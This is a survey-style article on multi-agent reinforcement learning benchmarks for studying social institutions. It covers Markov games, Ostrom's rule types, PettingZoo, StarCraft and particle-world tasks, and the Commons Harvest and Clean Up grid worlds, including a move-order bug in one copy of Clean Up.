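# Multi-agent reinforcement learning benchmarks for social and institutional behaviour: what exists and what is missing

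## Learning agents, environments and institutions

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in the same simulated world, called the environment. After every action the environment returns a number, the reward, and each agent gradually shifts towards the actions that brought it more. A benchmark is an environment with a fixed procedure for scoring and comparing learning methods. Most benchmarks in common use are games, navigation tasks or driving tasks. A smaller group models social life, such as people sharing a fishery, paying taxes, applying for loans or waiting for a hospital bed. Researchers use these to study how a tax schedule or lending rule works once people adapt to it, and whether the outcome is fair.

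A village fishing ground is a convenient example because it is simple enough to program and social scientists have studied many real ones. Ten households each own a boat and fish from one shared stock of breeding fish.

### One step of the environment

Each step represents one day. In the morning, each agent receives an observation, say its own catch from yesterday and the boats within sight. Its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, then determines whether it stays home or sets its net at the reef or the outer bank. The environment takes in all ten actions, removes the caught fish from the stock, lets the rest breed, and gives each agent a new observation and a reward, here the number of crates its boat landed. After perhaps 300 days, the episode ends and the environment restarts with a full stock.

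The order in which code handles events within a step can affect the results. The boats are supposed to move at the same moment, but a computer usually handles them one after another, and if two boats steer for the same spot, the code has to break the tie. In *PettingZoo*, which introduces a library of multi-agent environments, Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) found faulty tie-breaking in a popular set of grid worlds for studying shared resources. In a different environment, a chase game, they swapped the order of two lines of code and the reward of the learned policy rose by up to 22%. If the fishing program always settled ties in favour of boat 1, household 1 would become richer, and part of the inequality a researcher measured would come from the order in which the code lists the boats.

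### The Markov game

The standard mathematical model of such a world is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proposed it in 1994 as a basis for learning agents. It has six parts:

- *n* agents, here the ten households;
- a set *S* of states, where a state *s* records everything that bears on what happens next, such as the size of the stock and the place of every boat;
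- a set of actions *Aᵢ* for each agent *i*;
- a transition function *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*₁, …, *aₙ*), the probability that state *s′* follows when the agents take the actions *a*₁ to *aₙ* in state *s*;
- a reward function *Rᵢ*(*s*, *a*₁, …, *aₙ*, *s′*) for each agent;
- a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that come later.

Each agent tries to maximise the expected value of *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …, where *r*₀ is its reward today, *r*₁ its reward tomorrow, and so on. With *γ* = 0.9, ten crates a day for ever are worth 100 crates today, and a crate twenty days from now is worth about an eighth of a crate today. An agent with a low *γ* therefore has little reason to spare the stock. Both *T* and *Rᵢ* depend on every agent's actions, so one boat's catch depends on where the other nine go.

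Fishers do not see the fish stock directly. A partially observable Markov game models this by adding a set of possible observations for each agent and an observation function that determines what each agent sees in a given state. A poor catch may mean that the stock is collapsing or that the day was unlucky, and the two cases call for different actions. An agent that sees only today's catch cannot tell which has happened, but a memory of past catches helps.

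Suppose instead that the village pools its catch and every household receives the same reward. This is a Dec-POMDP (decentralised partially observable Markov decision process), which, according to *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling* (2025), differs from the general partially observable game only in its common reward. Sharing the reward removes the conflict of interest but makes it hard to learn which agent's actions earned the reward. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes two agents who gather resources for a joint score. One walks away from a resource just as the other picks one up, the score rises, and the first agent learns to walk away. A shared reward also limits the study of institutions, because rules that restrain greed serve no purpose where nobody can gain at another's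 expense, although rules for coordination still do. Most social environments therefore keep the rewards separate, and many of them are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so.

### Learning from reward

An untrained agent acts more or less at random. In Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, the agent keeps a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*): the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and does as well as it can from then on. After every step it moves one estimate slightly towards what has just happened:

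new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × (*r* + *γV*(*s′*))

Here *r* is the reward, *V*(*s′*) is the best estimate available in the next state, and *α* is the learning rate. Suppose a fisher's estimate for the reef is 100 crates, with *α* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.9. A good day brings 20 crates, and the next state is also worth 100. The new estimate is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (20 + 90) = 101. Many small updates like this one produce a policy. In larger worlds a neural network replaces the table, and some methods adjust the probabilities of the actions directly, but reward drives the changes in the same way.

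For a single learner, Q-learning converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and *α* shrinks at a suitable pace. The proof assumes that the world holds still. With several learners it does not. In the spirit of the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one can write down the transition function that agent *i* faces from its own seat, with the policies *πⱼ* of the others folded in:

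*Tᵢ*(*s′* | *s*, *aᵢ*) = Σ *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*₁, …, *aₙ*) × Π *πⱼ*(*aⱼ* | *s*)

The sum runs over every combination of actions the other agents might take, and the product runs over those agents. When a neighbour's policy changes, *Tᵢ* changes too, even though the fish breed as before. An agent's expected return can therefore change while its own policy and the environment stay fixed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives this as the reason why the convergence guarantees for single learners fail. In the example, the reef was worth 101 crates while the neighbours fished the bank, but that estimate is out of date once they have discovered the reef too.

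A score in a multi-agent environment is a score against particular opponents or neighbours, and Littman's experiment shows how much they can matter. Two players met in a toy version of soccer on a four-by-five grid, with the same rules throughout. Policies that Q-learning had produced in a million steps won more than 99% of their games against an opponent that moved at random. Littman then froze these policies and trained a new challenger against each, and the frozen policies won no games. Policies from a variant that prepares for the worst possible opponent still won 35% and 37.5% of their games against challengers trained to beat them. Littman attributes much of the collapse to Q-learning settling on one fixed action per state, which a challenger can learn to block.

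### What counts as an institution

North's *Institutions* (1991) defines institutions as "humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic and social interaction", and includes taboos, customs and codes of conduct alongside constitutions, laws and property rights. Ostrom's *Understanding Institutional Diversity* (2005) defines them as the prescriptions that people use to organise repeated interactions of every kind, including those within families and governments. Some of these prescriptions are rules, which are shared understandings about what people must, may or must not do, backed by some prospect of monitoring and punishment. Taken together, these definitions describe an institution as a set of rules that people in a given setting use and enforce.

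North, in *Institutions and the Performance*, separates the rules of the game from the organisations that play it. In a fishery, for example, a fishers' cooperative is a player and the agreement on who may fish is an institution. Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions?*, disagrees and counts organisations such as firms as institutions too. North's division is more convenient for simulation because players correspond to agents, while the programmer has to supply the rules separately.

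Statutes alone do not show which rules are in use. *Laws, Norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework* sorts formal laws into those that roughly match the rules in use, those that match them only with the help of social norms, and those that have no apparent relation to them. Hodgson says more bluntly that a law people ignore is not a rule. A closed season that nobody observes or enforces is not an institution in this sense, even if the government has officially published it.

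Physical limits are not institutions either. A storm and a village ban on Sunday fishing both keep boats ashore, and they look the same in a record of daily catches. But people can break the ban, enforce it laxly or repeal it, and the next village, with the same weather, may rest on Fridays instead. Hodgson observes that people don't need a rule where nature leaves only one option.

Formal game theory omits this distinction. Ostrom cites the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, for whom rules matter only because they determine which choices lead to which outcomes. A Markov game likewise combines the effects of weather and law in *T* and *Rᵢ* without separating them. In real settings, Ostrom points out, people can always break a rule, whereas agents in a Markov game can do so only if the programmer has provided an action for it.

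### Seven types of rule

Ostrom and Sue Crawford sort rules by the part of a situation that each rule directly affects. For each type, they also state what holds when no such rule exists.

| Type | What it settles | On the fishing ground | If no such rule exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Which roles there are | Fisher and guard | There is one role |
| Boundary | Who may enter or leave a role | Only villagers may fish | Anyone may fish |
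| Choice | What the holder of a role must, may or must not do | One net per boat | Any physically possible action |
| Aggregation | Whose agreement a decision needs | A majority vote opens the season | Everyone acts independently |
| Information | Who may or must tell what to whom | Boats report their catch each evening | Anyone may say anything over any available channel |
| Payoff | Rewards and penalties | A fine for a second net | People keep what they can take and defend |
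| Scope | Which outcomes are allowed | No fish may come from the spawning ground | Any physically possible outcome |

When every entry in the last column applies, Ostrom calls the situation a Hobbesian state of nature. That term also fairly describes a plain grid world in which identical agents collect things and keep them. Leaving this state takes more than one rule change. In Ostrom's example game, two households could trade, but one can snatch the other's goods instead. Establishing even elementary property rights there requires seven separate rules, including one that creates a judge and one that obliges the judge to act.

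Real fishing villages use some of these rules far more than others. Ostrom reports Edella Schlager's study of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 of which had at least one boundary rule. Those 33 tended to handle their common problems better than the other 11. Of the 33, 30 admitted only people who lived nearby, and two-thirds also specified which gear to use. None of the fisheries set an annual catch from an estimate of what the stock could yield. An environment built around a cap on the total catch therefore models a rule that these fishers did not choose, although such a cap is easy to program and fishery economists often recommend it.

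### Three ways to code a rule

For example, a choice rule might be "one net per boat", where a boat's first net brings in ten crates a day and a second would add six.

The programmer can write a one-net limit into the environment's physics by leaving a second net out of the set of actions and capping each boat's catch at what one net holds. The rule then works like a natural constraint, because no boat can break it and nobody has to monitor compliance. This is enough for some questions, such as whether the stock would recover if every boat complied. Ostrom grants that assuming lawful behaviour is often a useful simplification, and that it works well for football, where referees watch the players constantly.

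The environment can also leave the second net available and have the reward function subtract a fine each time a boat uses it. If the fine is 15 crates, using the second net leaves the boat nine crates worse off, and the agents learn not to use it. If the fine is four crates, the boat comes out two crates ahead, and the agents learn to break the rule every day. Agents can now violate the rule, but every violation is detected and fined, and detection uses no resources.

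The programmer can instead make another agent responsible for enforcement. This guard has its own observations, actions and rewards, and can choose whether to patrol and whether to fine a boat. If the guard catches and fines a second net with probability *p*, using the net raises a fisher's expected reward whenever 6 is greater than 15*p*, that is, whenever *p* is below 40%. The guard's policy determines *p*, and that policy may still be changing. Suppose patrolling takes effort and the guard is rewarded only through fines. Once the fishers obey, there are no fines to collect, so the guard learns to stay ashore, *p* falls, and the fishers start using second nets again. The guard may also spare its relatives. Ostrom raises this case for the judge in the trading game. If the rule permits the judge to punish but doesn't require it, a household headed by the judge's brother will weigh its choices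 differently.

Field studies suggest that this last version is the most realistic. Ostrom reports that Shui Yan Tang examined 15 government-run irrigation systems and found that water theft was a problem on most of them and endemic on the three without guards. Fishers often watch each other instead of relying on a guard, in one case by gossiping over short-wave radio about who has put out too much net. Modelling this would mean giving every simulated fisher an extra action for reporting or punishing. That would make learning harder, because more agents would be adapting to one another, and the results may depend on how the programmer chose to reward the guard.

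A guard who learns can come to enforce a rule unequally without anyone having planned it, for example after finding that boats from one family pay the fine and boats from another make trouble, whereas physics or an automatic fine produces unequal enforcement only if the programmer writes it in. The way a rule is coded also determines whether the villagers can change it. Because *T* and *Rᵢ* stay fixed for the whole game, the villagers can raise the fine only if its size is part of the state and some action, such as a vote, alters it.

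Some researchers prefer to supply no rules and see whether the agents develop them. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, a collection of more than 50 simulated worlds, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) separate the physical part of each world from the agents who live in it. They hope that groups in training will form a civil society with its own norms and institutions. A rule of the kind that Ostrom and North describe, whether programmed or learned, needs someone who can break it and someone who may or may not respond to the violation. Which existing environments contain institutions in this sense, and would that change what a researcher concludes about fairness?

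## What the standard environment libraries contain

Many researchers take their environments from a library, a collection in which every environment accepts the same commands, so a learning method written for one also runs on the others. Terry and colleagues built PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent environments modelled on Gym, which is for single agents. PettingZoo contains almost no simulated institutions.

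### PettingZoo

The 2021 release contained 63 environments in six families. The table compares them with what the library appears to contain after the April 2026 changes.

| Family | What the agents do | After April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Play multiplayer console games such as *Space Invaders* and *Warlords* | Still included |
| Classic | Play board and card games such as chess, Go and poker | Still included, with fewer games |
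| Butterfly | Cooperate in small arcade games, for example fighting off zombies | Three of the original five |
| Particle worlds (MPE) | Move dots around a plane to reach landmarks, chase each other or send signals | In a separate package, MPE2 |
| MAgent | Fight, hunt or gather food in large crowds on a grid | In a separate package, MAgent2 |
| SISL | Surround fleeing targets, hunt food or carry a package on robot legs | Two of the original three |

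The last column combines several records. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2026) report that PettingZoo, which the foundation maintains, dropped the particle worlds and the food-hunting game Waterworld in version 1.26.0. An older Farama menu lists what the library contained before then. MAgent was already missing from that menu because it had become a standalone package, as earlier Farama notes mention. The library has therefore become smaller and more purely a collection of games, although anyone can still install the separate packages.

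None of the six families is built around a tax, a court or a vote. In chess, the program enforces the rules perfectly, so no player has to decide whether to punish a breach. The original release included an environment called Prison, but it had no guards and its agents never interacted. Each agent earned a point whenever it had walked from one end of its cell to the other. Terry and colleagues wrote it as the simplest possible multi-agent game, for finding errors in code.

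PettingZoo's model of time is more interesting for the study of institutions than the environments it contains. Agents take turns, whereas in a Markov game they all move at once. One agent receives its observation and acts, then the environment gives out any resulting rewards and selects the next agent. Terry and colleagues call this the agent environment cycle. The environment can also take turns, like another agent, to carry out chance events such as fish breeding.

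Terry and colleagues prove that every game with simultaneous moves and partial observation has an equivalent game with turns, and vice versa, so using turns loses no generality. For example, one simultaneous move by ten fishing boats becomes eleven turns. During the first ten, the program stores each boat's choice without showing it to the others. On the eleventh, it carries out all ten choices together.

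When agents act in turns, a researcher can trace each reward to the action that caused it. For example, suppose a household earns 10 for landing ten crates of fish and a guard fines it 15. In a turn-based environment, the household's agent receives +10 after its own action and −15 after the guard's. If they move simultaneously, it receives only the total of −5, which could also result from a torn net. A researcher needs the separate rewards to study whether the guard treats households differently.

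The chase game mentioned earlier, where swapping two lines of code raised rewards, shows how much a lumped reward can obscure when it mixes skill with chance. Eight pursuers hunt 30 randomly moving targets, and each pursuer that helps surround a target earns 5. The program moved the targets after the pursuers but before checking for captures, so a properly surrounded target could still escape by chance. The swap removed this element of chance, which accounts for the 22% gain. With a second learning algorithm, the gain was 16%.

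### Traffic rules in MetaDrive

*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) is a driving simulator that assembles roads at random or copies them from recorded traffic. Most of its tasks train one car. Others put 10 to 40 learning cars in the same scene, which can be a roundabout, an intersection without traffic lights, a row of tollgates, a bottleneck, a parking lot or a randomly generated road. Each car has its own destination and reward, so their interests can conflict. Li and colleagues expect that drivers at the intersection will have to negotiate and behave socially.

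At each step before the last, a car receives

reward = forward progress + 0.1 × (speed ÷ 80 km/h)

At the last step, the agent receives +10 for reaching its destination, or −5 for crashing or leaving the road. If progress is measured in metres, a 200-metre drive earns about 200 points plus a small speed bonus at every step, so the −5 is tiny by comparison. A crash lowers the total reward mainly because it ends the drive, and the agent earns nothing for the remaining distance. Li and colleagues found the progress term to be the most important part of the reward.

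The designers set the traffic rules before training. Cars must stay on the road and stop for three seconds at a tollgate, and a car that leaves the tollgate early fails. The tollgate follows a fixed script, takes no money and applies the same rule to every car. It works like an automatic fine in the fishing village example, because no agent can change the rule or choose to overlook an offence.

Cars can still learn informal habits such as queueing and giving way. Li and colleagues compared five learning methods by the share of episodes in which a car reached its destination. The best method for each scene achieved between 74% and 84%, except in the parking lot, where none exceeded 21%. The parking lot has eight spaces and requires cars to reverse and make room for one another.

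MetaDrive's success rates do not show which cars yielded to which. A roundabout where the same cars always wait could score as well as one where drivers take turns. The generated scenes also lack pedestrians and cyclists, so they do not involve dividing the road between stronger and weaker users. MetaDrive could support a study of priority and waiting times, but researchers would have to add the measurements and probably a rule that agents can influence.

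### StarCraft and the particle worlds

Two other suites matter more for published research than anything in the table's first three rows. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) has 23 maps for small battles from the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Each agent commands one unit, sees only part of the battlefield and works with its teammates to defeat an opposing army. The particle worlds are nine simple tasks in which dots move about a plane. In Spread, for instance, the agents must together cover all the landmarks.

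Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, examined how researchers tested their methods in 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 and recorded 29 environments. StarCraft appeared in 37 papers and supplied 46.9% of the evaluation data, while the particle worlds appeared in 33 and supplied 20.3%. The other 27 environments supplied the remaining third. Simple matrix games, in which players choose from a small table of payoffs, were the most common of these, appearing in nine papers.

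This concentration developed quickly. In the early years, most researchers tested methods on environments they had built themselves or on MazeBase, a maze library. The particle worlds were the most popular in 2019, and StarCraft has led since 2020.

The count ends in April 2022 and covers only cooperative work, in which the agents share one reward. Almost by definition, this excludes fishery games with self-interested players, tax games and bargaining games. The count therefore shows how narrow the testing of team learning had become, but not how often researchers across the whole field used social dilemmas.

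Newer releases mostly offer better-maintained versions of familiar tasks, such as pursuits and battles. JaxMARL, a library that runs many environments at once on graphics processors, includes its own particle worlds and a simplified StarCraft. The Farama Foundation's *Third-Party Environments* lists outside adaptations of a football simulator, SMAC and its successor, SMACv2. The foundation's *Release Notes* (2026) for MPE2, the new home of the particle worlds, list a release candidate for version 1.0.0 in March 2026.

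### Are most environments games or navigation?

*MAFE* (Lazri, Nakra and colleagues, 2025) introduces simulators of lending, health care and education, and justifies them partly by the limits of existing environments. Its appendix states that most multi-agent environments "focus on specialized applications, such as games or autonomous navigation" and have limited relevance to fairness. It gives no count to support this, only two citations, one to PettingZoo and one to MetaDrive.

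PettingZoo's families are games, chases and physical control tasks, and MetaDrive consists of driving, so both libraries fit the description. But they are only two of many, and MetaDrive was built for driving research, so finding only driving there is weak evidence for the general claim. Melting Pot alone is nearly as large as PettingZoo's 2021 release, and its designers built it to study social behaviour. Whether "most environments" are games depends on which libraries are counted and on whether nine particle tasks count as nine environments or one.

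The claim that games and simple movement tasks dominate is stronger if it is about which environments researchers use rather than which ones exist. A list of existing environments gives the same weight to one that only its creators have used as to StarCraft, which appeared in half of the papers that Gorsane and colleagues examined. The dominance of games and simple movement tasks is well documented for cooperative research up to 2022. For multi-agent learning as a whole, it is a reasonable impression, but Lazri and colleagues did not test it.

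Their remark about fairness needs qualification, because researchers do study fairness in these games. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, September 2026) introduced a method that searches for situations in which a trained team divides its rewards unevenly. The paper tests the method on three tasks with three agents each: covering landmarks in a particle world, collecting food on an eight-by-eight grid, and chasing a single prey.

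Wang and Xie score each episode with Jain's fairness index, where *xᵢ* is the total reward of agent *i* and *N* the number of agents:

*J* = (Σ*xᵢ*)² ÷ (*N* × Σ*xᵢ*²)

The index is 1 when all agents receive the same amount and 1/*N* when one agent receives everything. If two foragers share the food equally and the third gets none, the index is 4/6, or about 0.67. Wang and Xie set the failure threshold at this level for the foraging task and at 0.80 for the other two tasks.

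The program then searches for unfair episodes by modifying earlier ones. It keeps episodes that look unfair or in which the agents were nearly indifferent between actions, changes positions and speeds partway through, and runs the team again from there. In the chase, where three agents that had learned independently pursued one prey, it found about 4,500 unfair episodes, compared with about 880 for random testing. A developer who checks only average performance can evidently miss many such episodes.

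Unfairness has a narrow meaning in these games. In the chase, a predator's reward at each step is minus its distance from the prey, so an "unfair" episode may be one where two predators close in while the third lags behind. The predators do not divide the prey among themselves. In the foraging task, one agent has twice the skill level of the others, and the index treats an equal split as ideal regardless of what each agent contributed. Neither task has demographic groups, a record of need or a rule that someone could apply unequally. Wang and Xie have good evidence that their search finds uneven rewards, but we can infer little from this about whether it would find discrimination by a simulated bank.

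Wang and Xie say they used only three environments and two learning algorithms because of the computation required. They justify their choice of environments by saying that all three are widely used and represent different kinds of task, namely navigation, foraging and pursuit. Their method for testing fairness was therefore evaluated in much the same environments as methods for winning battles.

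### Why researchers keep choosing games

Games are attractive as benchmarks partly because they come with a score. Half of the papers in the meta-analysis by Gorsane and colleagues reported win rates, which need no explanation. A simulated hospital has no such score, so its designers must decide how many deaths outweigh a budget overrun, and whether a gap between two districts matters more than the average. A critic who weighs these things differently can reject the resulting ranking of methods.

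Games also need no outside data. A chess program implements the game itself, so it doesn't have to be checked for realism. A loan simulator needs realistic applicants and a believable model of how default affects them. Realism can be hard to achieve even in driving, where recorded data are plentiful. Li and colleagues trained cars on growing numbers of randomly generated roads, then tested them on scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. Adding more varied generated roads did not improve performance on the recorded scenes, but adding recorded scenes to the training set did. Few institutions have an archive like Waymo's that could be used to build a simulation.

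Low computing requirements could explain why the particle worlds spread, since the computer only has to move a few dots. But StarCraft also spread, and it is among the most computationally demanding multi-agent environments. Researchers cut their independent training runs from between 10 and 20 in an earlier StarCraft task to about five, and Gorsane and colleagues suspect that the computing demands are the reason. StarCraft came with maps of varying difficulty and with PyMARL, a free package of ready-made learning algorithms, so researchers could compare a new method with established ones without programming those again.

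Those comparisons are less reliable than one might expect from a shared benchmark. Gorsane and colleagues found widely differing scores for the same algorithm, QMIX, on the same StarCraft maps. On one map, scores still differed when they compared only results with the same software version and length of training. They also reanalysed an earlier study of 14 maps in which QMIX had beaten a rival called VDN. When they kept only six of the maps, two easy, two medium and two hard, QMIX's advantage disappeared, and VDN even seemed to learn from less experience than QMIX. Researchers can therefore influence which algorithm wins by choosing the maps. By 2021, the best published methods also won almost every battle on most of the 14 popular maps, which made it hard to tell good methods apart.

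There is still a serious case for simple games. Gorsane and colleagues want more tests on unfamiliar tasks, but they accept that such tests can make measurement less precise and that learning methods may need many years to cope with them. For some questions, they think researchers do better to take small, exact steps in traditional environments, provided the designers fix the set of tasks in advance. Terry and colleagues' chase game also supports using simple environments. Its rules fit into a short paragraph, yet a mistake in the order of two lines went unnoticed. Such a mistake would be much harder to find in a simulated welfare state with hundreds of assumptions, and researchers might take its effects for a finding about welfare.

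Simple games are also useful for ruling methods out. If an algorithm cannot divide food evenly among three agents on a small grid, there is little reason to trust it to allocate hospital beds. Success on the grid is weaker evidence that it would allocate beds well, because a hospital adds things the grid never tested, such as patients who differ in need and officials who can bend a rule. Using simple games is therefore well justified for claims about learning algorithms, but much less so for claims about institutions.

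### The programming interface is rarely the obstacle

PettingZoo's interface, the set of commands through which learning code and environment exchange information, seems able to express institutions, so the limits of standard software probably don't explain why they are rare. It lets agents enter and leave during an episode, so a boundary rule could allow a village to expel a fisher. The environment decides who acts next, so it can call a vote or give the guard a turn after each catch. Agents can also have different observations, actions and goals, which is all that a fisher and a guard would require. The Butterfly game Prospector already had two classes of agent that differed in all three.

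Shimmy, a tool described in the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* of April 2023, converts environments written for other systems to the PettingZoo interface, so they don't have to be rewritten. Lazri and colleagues' lending, health and education simulators use commands similar to PettingZoo's and return the measurements needed for fairness alongside the rewards.

PettingZoo is slow for very large populations because it steps through the agents one at a time in Python, a comparatively slow language. Terry and colleagues warn of serious delays with significantly more than 10,000 agents. A parallel mode that accepts all actions together saves some of this time, but they think that truly large populations call for another language. They consider the limit acceptable in practice, which is true for a fishing village but not for a city of 200,000 taxpayers who each learn how much income to declare.

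Lazri and colleagues' loan simulator avoids the problem by modelling only the bank's three departments as agents. Applicants are rows in a table, so the number of agents stays at three however many people apply. The same approach would let a tax office learn in a city of any size, but the residents would respond according to formulas the programmer wrote, so they could evade the tax only in ways the programmer had thought of.

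## Shared resources and public goods in grid worlds

In StarCraft battles and landmark tasks, every agent receives the same reward, so none can profit at the others' expense. Since 2017, researchers, many of them at DeepMind, have built environments where agents can profit that way. Most are grid worlds, flat maps of square cells on which agents move one cell at a time. The two that recur throughout this research are Commons Harvest, where agents can exhaust a shared resource, and Clean Up, where some agents have to maintain a public good.

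### When a game is a social dilemma

In a simple public goods game, five agents can each pay 1 into a common project. Each payment yields 2, which is divided equally among all five, so every agent gets 0.4. If all five pay, each receives 2, a net gain of 1, whereas if nobody pays, nobody gains anything. But an agent recovers only 0.4 of its own payment, so it is always 0.6 better off keeping its money, whatever the others do.

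| Other agents who pay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for paying | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Payoff for not paying | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots these two rows as lines against the number of other cooperators. The gap between the lines at any point is what an agent gains by defecting. Here an agent always gets 0.6 more by not paying, so selfish agents all end up not paying and get 0 each (the left end of the upper line). If everyone paid, each would get 1 (the right end of the lower line).

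Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, defined such dilemmas for two players in a Markov game, and Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the definition to any number *N*. Let *C*(*k*) be what a cooperator earns when *k* of the others cooperate, and *D*(*k*) what a defector earns. The game is a sequential social dilemma if:

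- everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting: *C*(*N* − 1) > *D*(0);
- everyone cooperating beats being the only cooperator: *C*(*N* − 1) > *C*(0);
- defecting pays better when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both: *D*(*k*) > *C*(*k*) for small *k*, for large *k*, or for both.

The payment game has both fear and greed. The Stag Hunt, a classic two-player game, has only fear. If both hunters stay, each gets 4. If one deserts, the deserter gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both desert, each gets 1. A hunter who could rely on the partner would stay, so a believable promise might solve the problem. It would not solve the payment game, because an agent there gains by defecting even if it is certain that all the others will pay.

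Cooperating takes a single move in the payment game but many days of restraint on a fishing ground, so Leibo and colleagues treat cooperation as a property of policies. To draw a Schelling diagram for a grid world, a researcher therefore needs cooperating and defecting policies to mix in different proportions. Hughes and colleagues obtained them by altering the environment, for example by making some agents unable to clean the river in Clean Up. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) took cooperators from groups trained on a shared reward and defectors from groups trained on individual rewards. The resulting diagram describes only the policies used, and others might give different curves.

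Studying a grid world takes more work than writing down a payoff table, but the table can hide differences that matter. Leibo and colleagues studied two games, one in which two agents compete for apples and another in which two wolves hunt together. Both reduced to the same kind of table, a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet they found a factor that encouraged cooperation in one game and discouraged it in the other. Someone who had only the tables would have expected that factor to have the same effect in both games.

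### Commons Harvest

In Commons Harvest, agents walk around a field and eat apples, each worth a reward of 1. An eaten apple can grow back only if at least one other apple remains within two cells of it. In the version that Agapiou and colleagues describe, the chance of regrowth per step is 2.5% with three or more apples nearby, 0.5% with two and 0.1% with one.

In a two-by-two block of four apples, an eaten apple grows back after about 40 steps on average. If agents eat a second apple before the first regrows, each missing apple takes about 200 steps to return, and with only one apple left, about 1,000. Once an agent eats the last apple, the patch stays bare until the episode ends. An agent alone on the map has no reason to eat that apple, except near the end of the episode. When other agents are present, an agent that spares it may just be leaving it for another to eat.

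In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) first trained one agent alone, and it learned to harvest almost as well as possible without destroying the apple patches. They then trained groups in which each agent learned from its own reward. For about 900 episodes these agents were poor at finding apples, so the field stayed full of apples and the group collected nearly as many as it ever would. The agents then got better at finding apples, and by the height of what Perolat and colleagues call the tragedy phase, they were stripping the field about halfway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

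The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its original level. Perolat and colleagues attribute this to fighting. Every agent has a beam that removes whoever it hits from the game for 25 steps. The agents learned that removing a rival left more apples for them, and they used the beam more and more. This left fewer agents on the field at any moment, so the apples had time to regrow. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable policies. Someone who looked only at the total harvest could have mistaken the recovery for learned restraint.

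In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. That agent took over a small territory, kept the others out, harvested sustainably and collected more apples than they did. Inequality also rose on maps with areas that an agent could close off. The territory works somewhat like Ostrom's boundary rules, which determine who may fish, but it lasts only as long as its holder can use the beam. Perolat and colleagues note that people playing a similar game in a laboratory also often cooperated by dividing the resource into territories.

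### Clean Up

In Clean Up, which Hughes and colleagues introduced, agents maintain a shared resource by doing unrewarded work rather than by limiting how much they eat. Apples grow in an orchard, and waste collects in a river some distance away. The apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and beyond a threshold they stop growing. In the original game for five agents, new waste appears with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40% of the river. Every episode begins with the river at that level, so nobody can eat until an agent goes to the river and cleans it. While the cleaner is away, the others can eat whatever grows.

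In Clean Up, agents that learn only from their own reward mostly fail to get started. Their average return was 0 in the version by Guo and colleagues, and the standard selfish learners that Hughes and colleagues used as a baseline also failed. Those baseline learners failed in Commons Harvest too, but in a different way. Agents in Commons Harvest do well before training and get worse as they become skilful, whereas agents in Clean Up start with no reward and have to discover by chance a series of actions whose benefit comes later and goes largely to others.

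The Schelling diagrams by Guo and colleagues also show different motives for defecting in the two games. In Clean Up, apples grow only if at least three agents clean, and the motive is greed, because a defector earns more than the cooperators once enough agents cooperate. In the open-field version of Commons Harvest, the motive is fear, because one defector who eats the last apples badly hurts everybody else. If all the others cooperate, though, an agent does better by joining them. If these curves hold for other policies, reliable promises could help a lot in open-field Commons Harvest, while Clean Up would need something that changes the payoffs.

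Researchers have since used Clean Up for fairness experiments, for instance with agents that lose reward when they get ahead of the others.

### An error in the order of moves

Many researchers have used an open-source copy of Clean Up that Vinitsky and colleagues published in 2019. It contained the tie-breaking error mentioned earlier, which went unnoticed for years until Terry and colleagues found it.

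An agent in this copy cleans with a main beam and two parallel side beams, each up to five cells long. Every beam stops at the first dirty cell it meets. The program fired the agents' beams one after another, in the same order at every step.

Suppose two dirty river cells lie in a line. Agent A can reach only the near one, while agent B's beam can reach either. If A fires first, it cleans the near cell, and B's beam then passes over that cell and cleans the far one. If B fires first, its beam stops at the near cell and cleans it, which leaves A nothing to clean and the far cell still dirty. The agents' positions and actions are the same in both cases, so the firing order alone determines whether two cells are cleaned or one, and whether A cleans any.

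Terry and colleagues demonstrate the mechanism but do not estimate how much it changed published scores. The error was in the open-source copy, so it does not in itself discredit the results of Hughes and colleagues. It may have little effect on a group's total harvest. It is more likely to distort comparisons between agents, because the number of cells an agent has cleaned is the obvious measure of its contribution. A researcher could mistake A for a free-rider when A only had an unlucky position in the list. If the first half of the list represented one group of villagers and the second half another, the error could look like a difference between the groups.

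Repeating the experiment with new random seeds would not remove the bias, because the agents would still move in the same order. Swapping the agents' labels and rerunning the experiment would reveal it. In their training runs on Melting Pot, Agapiou and colleagues varied each agent's place in the list from episode to episode. This spreads any such advantage across all the agents, although the amount of waste removed in a given step could still depend on who moves first.

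### Melting Pot and unfamiliar partners

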